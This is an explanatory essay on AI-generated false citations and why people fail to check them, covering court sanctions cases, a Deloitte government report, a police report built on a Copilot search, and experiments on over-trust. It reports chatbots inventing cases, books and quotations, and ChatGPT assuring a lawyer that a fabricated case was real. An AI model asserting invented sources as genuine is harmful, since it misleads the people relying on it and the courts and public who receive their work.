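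People whose work depends on sources have repeatedly failed to look up citations, even though a small risk of error can justify the expense. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $400 an hour and looking up a citation takes three minutes, or $20. If citing an invented case costs the lawyer $5,000, checking saves money on average when more than about one citation in 250 is false.

### How a language model invents a source

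A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. It learned what is likely from a very large amount of text, including many legal citations. These follow a fixed pattern: the two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a law report series, a page number, a court and a year. For a famous case, the likely continuation is usually correct because the case appeared so often in training. For an obscure point of law, the model may have learned the pattern but no case that fits. It can then produce a citation that looks right but refers to no real case, which is known as a hallucination.

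The way developers score their models can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the model's expected score.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this share at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. For a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 18 wrong answers and a rate of 4% means about one. How often a model is wrong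 overall also depends on how much it knows, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess.

Letting the program search a database before it answers reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that work this way. Those tools are now well out of date. Their errors included citing real cases that did not support the answer, which a reader can notice only by opening the case.

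Before chatbots, careless work often looked careless. Writers who had not read a source tended to cite it vaguely or leave out the page number, so an exact reference was some evidence that someone had consulted the source. A language model gives exact page numbers whether or not the book exists, in the same clean prose as the rest of the text.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York (*Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023)). The case began in a state court and moved to a federal one, where Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that Peter LoDuca, another lawyer at Schwartz's firm, therefore signed the court papers while Schwartz went on writing them.

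1. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late. Schwartz needed federal cases on time limits in international air travel, and his firm's research service gave him poor access to them. He turned to ChatGPT, first asking about the law in general and then asking for cases that supported his side.
2. On 1 March 2023 LoDuca filed the resulting document. He had not read the cases in it. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.
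3. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the document.
4. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by saying that he was going on holiday, when it was Schwartz who was away. Louisiana Law Blog (2023) lists this false statement among the missteps that Castel described.
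5. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. On 25 April the lawyers filed what they presented as extracts from the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel later described the legal analysis in one of them as gibberish.
6. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the lawyers began to tell the truth only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be punished. The next day, in *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023), he summoned Schwartz as well.

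Schwartz testified that he had heard about a new site and taken it for a "super search engine". When he could not find a case elsewhere, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. It had not occurred to him that the program could make one up. His testimony is unusually direct evidence of over-trust, which came from the program's reputation, since he had little experience of using it. He misunderstood what kind of machine he was using, because a search engine can return a bad result but does not normally write the page it links to.

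It explains only the first filing. After 15 March the lawyers had a specific warning from someone who had looked for the cases, and their only new check was to ask ChatGPT, which had supplied them. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, according to the headnotes in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023). He fined them and their firm $5,000 in all. Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) adds that they had to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of one of the six fake opinions. Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. Above the Law reported that he also dismissed Mata's claim but did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline.

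An opposing lawyer knows how to look up a citation and has a strong reason to do it. That is why this error lasted only two weeks, and why courts are a relatively safe place for such errors.

### A large firm and two judges

Schwartz worked at a small firm without a good research service, but large firms have made the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools, including products sold for legal research, to outline a brief. The lawyer sent the outline to colleagues at K&L Gates, an international firm working on the same side. They did not know it came from AI and put its contents into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

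Michael Wilner, the retired judge supervising that part of the case, asked about two of the citations. The lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained at least six errors. In May 2025 Wilner ordered the firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. He wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him, or at least interested him, and that he had almost cited the invented cases in an order.

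Two federal judges issued orders with AI-generated errors. In July 2025 Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed decisions. In the same month Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had paused a state law on diversity programmes in schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used the search tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Each judge said a draft had gone out before the usual review.

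If that account is right, these chambers had a working check but published the orders without using it. That left the checking to the parties, which is awkward because a lawyer needs some courage to tell a judge that an opinion contains invented quotations.

### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. Between June and October the list grew by about five cases a day.

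Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on invented material, along with a few judges' decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The list also omits cases in which a lawyer corrects a false citation before the judge mentions it, the parties settle first, or nobody notices the error. Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

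The list can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Suppose people have used AI in one million American filings since 2023, which is probably a low guess, since state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year. The 1,492 listed cases would then be about 0.15% of those filings. If courts noticed and recorded only one bad filing in 20, the true share would be about 3%.

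The growth is also hard to interpret, because more people use AI each year, judges and opponents have learned to look for false citations, and Charlotin's list is now well known enough that people send him cases. The share of users who fail to check could have fallen while the list grew tenfold. The number of bad filings still matters, because each one takes up somebody's time. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who complained of the cost to courts and opponents and of the harm to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions.

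### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to examine an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The subject was sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, known as robodebt, had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code after considering a proposal that set out the risks. At the end of the project, the team also used AI for two jobs that the proposal had not covered, which Deloitte (2025) called "publishing related tasks" in a letter to the Department of Finance. One was to shorten a summary of a court case about robodebt. The other was to complete and format the draft citations, for which the team gave the program its full list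 of sources.

The finished report, dated 4 July 2025, cited a non-existent book, with page numbers, on five of its pages. It attributed the book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She had published blog posts with similar titles and a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, so the program may have merged them when completing a partial reference. The report also attributed a second non-existent book to her and an invented quotation to a federal judge, and it cited a journal article that appeared not to exist. It gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist who questioned the department, used the article to support a point it did not make.

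The people who entered the prompts had the best chance to notice the errors, because they had the list of real sources and could have compared it with the program's output. Deloitte said all of them had been trained on the limits of AI and on checking its output against the source material. The most likely explanation is that they saw citation formatting as clerical work and expected the program to make small punctuation errors at most, not to add a book.

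Deloitte's internal review came next, and the firm said in its September letter that the review had followed its policies and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, gave a different account. Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) accepts that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The second account is easier to believe, because a reviewer who looked up the references would hardly have missed a book cited on five pages. The partner in charge could also have caught the problem, but Deloitte has not said publicly what that person checked. The unnamed partner was leaving the firm by December, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

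The department had the report for almost six weeks before publishing it on 14 August, according to a statement by its secretary, Natalie James, quoted in Region (2025). It had paid for expert assurance and did not know that AI had been used on the citations. No published document suggests that anyone at the department looked up any of them. The first person known to have done so was a reader, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney. He told the press that the report was full of fabricated references, according to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). Rudge was suspicious of one major book it cited because he knew the field and had never heard of the book.

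Deloitte's first explanations were incomplete. On 22 August, after a journalist's enquiry, Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked the firm for an answer the same day. Deloitte apologised for what it called poorly transcribed citations. It then told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told the department that AI was the cause, according to letters the department later released (*Urgent response requested*, Rishniw, 2025). She asked the firm to correct the record and repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the total.

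Deloitte did not publish an admission of its own at first. Its revised report appeared on the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' website on a Friday before a long weekend, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The revision removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. It needed further corrections, which the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page dates to 3 February 2026.

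Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true, since the main work was an analysis of computer code. But if that many references could be removed without changing the conclusions, the conclusions did not depend on them. The team seems to have added them because a serious report is expected to have references, and few people read them closely.

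The Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it knew that the same thing had not happened in its other work. By then, it had already happened in a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. That report, which cost nearly C$1.6 million, cited an article that one of its supposed authors called entirely fabricated, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors*. Paoli (2025), writing in *Fortune* that November, had found no public information about a refund for the report.

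### The football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on the safety of sports events, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, mainly because of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

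There was no such match. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, Gizmodo reported. The claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error, but that proves little, because these programs can give different answers to the same question.

Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the Home Secretary. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, of which the invented match was probably the least important. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by pro-Palestinian demonstrators. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000, but the Dutch police said it was 1,200.

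Some of these errors came from AI and others from people. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry report, says that a Copilot query produced some of the key claims about Amsterdam. But Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption".

The false claim about a West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in a document written eight days later. But the group's chair intended to use that document to consider the ban afresh, and had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Other false claims had reached the chair earlier, in a letter of 10 October that also drew on an AI search. Several people or bodies could have stopped them.

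| Who could have checked | Why the errors got through |
|---|---|
| The staff member who ran the AI searches | Allegedly did nothing to keep the inaccurate results out of the briefings |
| The force's intelligence unit | Some material bypassed it, and its commander had no part in preparing the report |
| The commander who wrote the report | Used the material without proper validation, and already expected trouble from Maccabi fans |
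| The senior officers who approved it | Did not demand the evidence behind it; the chief constable did not initially know about Copilot |
| The Safety Advisory Group | Was reluctant to second-guess the police, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record |
| The elected police and crime commissioner, after the ban | Accepted the chief constable's assurances while holding a Dutch report that contradicted them |

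Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. Confirmation bias fits the errors about Amsterdam, since nearly all of them made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous or the disorder look worse. It fits the West Ham error less well, because that error was only about whether a match took place, not how the fans behaved. A simpler explanation for it is that nobody thought a football fixture needed checking.

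The force then failed to check its own account of the mistake. When MPs asked Guildford on 1 December whether the match had come from AI, he said it had not and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because staff had not told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". A speaker told the House of Commons that the force had still been considering whether to authorise AI (Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*). An official ban on a tool can make staff less willing to say that they used it.

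Guildford retired after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced it was investigating him, three serving officers and the staff member who had used AI. It had made no findings against any of them.

### Fines, certificates and citation checkers

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected the publicity around *Mata* to teach lawyers and other professionals not to repeat the mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that assumption naive. Courts have since become less patient. A judge quoted by AFP in June 2026 wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. The judge also granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits.

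A $1,000 fine is a weak deterrent if few false citations are discovered. A lawyer who skips an hour of checking on each brief, and expects to be caught once in 100 briefs, saves 100 hours for each fine, which is worth far more than $1,000. Damage to the lawyer's reputation is a stronger reason to check. Neither the fine nor the damage to reputation does much to deter people who represent themselves, who also appear on Charlotin's list and have no licence to lose.

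The English High Court took a sterner approach in June 2025, when it dealt with two cases together. In one of them, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation. She said that guidance alone was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers followed it. That may be the most useful part of the judgment, because threats deter only lawyers who expect to be caught, whereas a firm can require a second person to look up every cited case.

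Some courts now require a certificate that the authorities cited in a filing are real. The UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules under which filers must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". American federal lawyers already vouch for their filings by signing them, as LoDuca did. A certificate adds something only if it makes the signer do a particular task, such as opening each case, and a hurried lawyer can still sign without doing it. Having signed the certificate does make that failure harder to excuse later.

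Duties to disclose AI use have a similar weakness. Deloitte's policy required it to tell the client, and the firm acknowledged to Rishniw that it had not. If AI use had been disclosed in the two long cases above, the department might have looked at the footnotes and Guildford might have given MPs a correct answer. But as AI becomes a normal part of writing, nearly every document will carry the same notice, and readers will learn little from it about which claims to check.

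Software that looks up citations is more promising. According to TinyApps, Charlotin offers a checker called Pelaikan, whose free version handles three documents a month. A program connected to a complete legal database can easily check whether a case exists, without relying on a language model's memory. A court could run such a checker on every filing as it arrives, including those from people without lawyers. The checker would be worse at detecting when a real case does not support the argument, and a clean result could encourage lawyers to stop reading the cases. It also would not have helped in Birmingham, where the false claims were not citations.

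### Over-trust, haste or negligence

Schwartz over-trusted ChatGPT in the ordinary sense, because he believed it could not invent a case. By 2025 that was harder to believe sincerely, at least for a lawyer. Deloitte's staff had been warned in training against that belief, and the firm sold advice that people should always review AI's work, Region noted. Deloitte was also enthusiastic about the technology and planned to invest $3 billion in generative AI by its 2030 financial year, according to Paoli (2025) in *Fortune*. Still, there is no evidence that this enthusiasm affected what the team believed about its footnotes.

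A person can know that chatbots make things up and still trust one to tidy a reference list. This is a failure of what Lee and See call functional specificity, because someone can know a machine's general faults without knowing which of its functions need watching. Warnings about hallucination would do little to prevent this mistake unless they named the task.

Haste is plausible in most of these cases but documented in few. Rudge, Avianca's lawyers and the Dutch police easily found the errors once they looked, so anyone could have done the checks. The judges' drafts went out before review, which suggests poor control over publication more than a shortage of time. West Midlands Police had eight days between the ban and the second report, and used them to collect more claims. Negligence describes these cases better than haste does, and it also describes the second *Lacey* brief, which the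 lawyers filed after a judge had told them where to look for errors.

Many of the people who failed to check did not know they were relying on a machine. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, the lawyers at K&L Gates trusted an outline from another firm, the Australian department trusted Deloitte, and Birmingham's advisory group trusted the police. Each received a document from a person or institution with a reputation for careful work, and nothing in it showed that a program had written parts of it. Beliefs about AI therefore cannot have made these recipients less careful. Such beliefs could have affected only the first user in each chain, and of those users, only Schwartz has said publicly what he expected of the program.

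## Do raised expectations by themselves make people check less?

Few of the people who failed to check a machine have said what they expected of it, so the cases alone cannot show how much high expectations contributed. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same machine, praising it to only one of them, and counting how often each group checked its results. Most of the relevant experiments either change people's expectations without recording whether they check anything, or record how readily people follow a machine without changing their expectations. Together, these experiments suggest that praise can raise trust a little, and that people often follow a machine's answers even when nobody has praised it.

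### How a lower estimate of error can stop a check

Under the checking rule, a check is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost, so praise can stop people checking just by lowering the error rate they expect. Suppose an accounts clerk uses a program that reads invoices and enters the amounts. Comparing an entry with its invoice takes £3 of the clerk's time and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the company £150. If the clerk thinks one entry in 20 is wrong, they expect each check to save £6. If a sales presentation lowers that estimate to one in 100, they expect a check to save only £1.20, so they stop checking.

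Experience should correct the new estimate if it is too low, but only if the clerk keeps checking. If one entry in 20 is wrong, 75 checks would turn up almost four errors on average, when a clerk who believed the presentation would expect fewer than one. Without checks, the clerk depends on suppliers to report errors. An underpaid supplier will probably complain, but an overpaid one may keep quiet, so too much optimism can last a long time if nobody reports the errors. Too much pessimism tends to correct itself, because a pessimistic clerk keeps checking and finds little wrong.

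### Changing what people expect of the same machine

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half the participants used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

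| What participants read about the chatbot | Trust in GPT-3 | Trust in ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about its users | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It will try to deceive them | 3.81 | 2.02 |

The comparison most like hype is between the first two rows. Praise raised trust in the GPT-3 chatbot modestly, by about half a point, or a third of a standard deviation. Ratings of its mental health advice rose more, from 3.65 to 4.52. Praise had no effect for ELIZA, whose users agreed strongly that it often said things that made no sense. This fits the idea that visible errors correct a false belief, and suggests that hype matters most for products whose faults are hard to see.

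However, these are ratings of trust, and the participants had no practical way to check the chatbot's advice. Being told that a program cares is also different from being told that it is accurate.

Other researchers have borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine and tested AI systems that do nothing. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and falsely told them that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. In the second of two experiments, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the sham system and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 either way. Afterward, they still rated their performance as better with the AI.

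The first experiment, with 255 people, came a little closer to measuring checking. One group read that the puzzles would get easier after a mistake and harder after a correct answer, which they could have tested by watching how the difficulty changed. They rated the puzzles as better adapted than a control group did (4.30 against 3.54 out of 7), although both groups had the same puzzles in random order. Kosch and colleagues concluded that participants had not validated the system. But nobody had asked the participants to do so, and it is hard to judge how difficult a word puzzle is, so a random sequence could easily have looked adapted.

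Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that an AI system would improve their performance, and half read that it was unreliable and would make them perform worse and feel more stressed. Again, there was no AI. On average, participants expected to get 142 of 200 letters right with the system on and 130 with it off, and the description they had read made no reliable difference to these expectations. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% with the sham system on and 89.4% with it off.

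Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task, so the experiment was an imperfect test. If the result holds, though, it points to a problem with all such studies. Participants arrive with a good opinion of AI, perhaps from publicity or from using it, and a paragraph from a researcher may not change that opinion much. The experiments could then miss a large effect of hype because every group had already been exposed to it.

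*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) is nearer to the ideal experiment. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach gave people different accuracy figures for a prediction model and recorded how often they followed its predictions. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change once people had seen how well the model did. How often people follow predictions is better evidence than a trust rating because it measures behaviour, but following a prediction is not the same as failing to check it.

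### Following a machine that nobody has praised

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

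Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. The figure of 79.8% exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong and 71.0% when it was set to be right. Bad advice therefore lowered scores by about 14 percentage points, and good advice raised them by about 25. If people kept behaving this way, the chatbot would improve their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Consulting it was reasonable, but participants were not good at recognising which answers to reject, and they were more confident with the chatbot than without it (77% against 65%).

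People with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, each standard deviation of additional trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. This may not show that expectations matter, because participants answered the questions about trust after doing the puzzles, and relying on the chatbot may have led them to report trusting it. The evidence Lee and See reviewed also counts against an effect of expectations, since a trusting disposition was a poor predictor of misuse.

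A second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with no limit (72.3% versus 74.6%). So time pressure did not make people defer more, at least on puzzles this short.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), which teaches managers at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, repeated their argument that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Scores on seven trick questions are too narrow to establish that claim.

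For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, to test whether people would still admit to not knowing something. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They deliberately used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. The table shows how often people declined to answer, counting blank and nonsense answers as declining.

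| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| Confidence ratings after each question | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| No confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Every row shows a drop, the largest from 44% to 3%. In the experiments with no money at stake, people with AI advice were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so the advice replaced some correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

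When wrong answers carry no penalty, people have little reason to say "I don't know" instead of accepting a suggestion, so the conditions with money are more informative. A correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile only if people thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. At the average rates in the experiment with the 41% and 8% figures, a person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

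The participants could not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong. Several stronger models often got all but the hardest question right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, so their results show how willing people were to answer but do not directly show whether they checked. No group received the same wrong answers from another person, so it is hard to say how much the effect depends on the source being an AI.

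Participants never saw the model's name, so the reputation of a particular product cannot explain these results. They might be explained by a general belief that AI knows things, or by the fact that an answer was on the screen and checking it would have taken effort.

### Seeing the machine fail

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look at slides of countryside and say whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after watching it make mistakes they distrusted it, even if it was reliable.

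Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, cite a later finding by the same researchers that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

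Algorithm aversion is compatible with the evidence of over-trust if people start with a high opinion of machines and then lower it sharply, sometimes too far, once they see an error. The checking rule predicts roughly this, except that a well-calibrated person would not abandon a machine that still beats the alternative. This explanation would also fit the "algorithm appreciation" that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019. People in their experiments gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but they generally had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

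*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports an experiment that does not fit the pattern. A robot guided each participant to a room, but it guided half of them badly. Minutes later an alarm went off, smoke filled the corridor, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it get the route wrong. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

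Those participants had to decide quickly in a frightening situation, while someone comparing two forecasts has time to think. They may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into real danger. Whatever the reason, the result shows that seeing a machine fail is not always enough to make people more careful with it.

This evidence helps explain why hospital staff and subpostmasters faced different problems. Hospital staff could easily recognise false sepsis alerts and false marks on mammograms, and they learned to dismiss many of them. Horizon's errors usually looked like a subpostmaster's mistake or theft, so they did little to lower the Post Office's opinion of the system.

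### Accountability, money and warnings

If people skip checks partly because an error has few consequences for them, holding them accountable should make them check more. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with simulated flight tasks in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). People who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

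Money and feedback together have a similar but limited effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people did the puzzles. Some of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback, though they still followed most of the wrong advice. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

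In one of the film experiments, the chance to win or lose 10 cents reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. With AI available, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People can evidently be more careful when they have a reason to be. But we can't infer much from such small stakes about how people would behave if their careers were at risk, and lawyers with far more to lose have cited invented cases in court filings.

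Warnings seem to be less dependable. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told that the mental health chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) puts the second figure at 24%. Either way, most of those warned did not believe the warning after trying the chatbot. They were right to trust their own experience, since the chatbot was not manipulative. Pattie Maes, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT News that it might be better to prime people to be careful and to understand that AI can hallucinate.

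Kloft and colleagues found that a warning can work better if people have to show that they understand it. In a follow-up, 90 people read the negative description of the sham AI online, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The others expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer the questions expected only about three more, a difference that could be due to chance, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

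An explanation can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When Dzindolet's team told students why the automated aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Knowing the cause of an error may make people feel they can allow for it. A company that explains in general terms why chatbots hallucinate could reassure its staff without teaching them which outputs to check.

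### How unchecked use might spread between colleagues

Most of these experiments study one person at a time, but people at work also see what their colleagues do. In August 2026, Biswas simulated this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. In the model, 400 artificial agents face a series of 100 tasks. For each task, an agent can do the work alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check its answer. Each agent has a belief about how good the AI is and updates it after every task. Checking reveals how good the answer was. Unchecked use gives a weaker, optimistically biased signal, because some bad answers pass for good ones.

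The agents' choice between checking and not checking follows a version of the rule for the accounts clerk. Let *w* be the believed chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *e* the chance that a check detects this, *g* the chance that the agent can then find the right answer alone, and *k* the cost of checking. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Leaving aside partly right answers, checking is the more attractive option when

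*w* × *e* × *g* > *k*.

Now suppose agents can see their colleagues using the AI without checking, and this makes unchecked use feel normal. Biswas represents this by making unchecked use more attractive in proportion to *u*, the share of an agent's colleagues who did it last time, weighted by their influence. If *s* is the strength of the effect, checking is more attractive only when

*w* × *e* × *g* > *k* + *s* × *u*.

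Seeing colleagues skip checks therefore affects agents as if checking took more effort. As more agents stop checking, *u* rises and this effect grows, so still more of them stop. With a poor AI and hard tasks, agents checked 29% of the time when *s* was zero and 0.2% when it was 0.6. The decline was gradual, so people in a real organisation might not notice it.

Biswas then set *s* at 0.3 and tried three remedies. "Regret" in the table is the average value an agent loses by not choosing the best option.

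| | Share of tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see unchecked use | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Unchecked use has 40% less influence | 17% | 0.20 |
| Agents also see checking | 100% | 0.07 |

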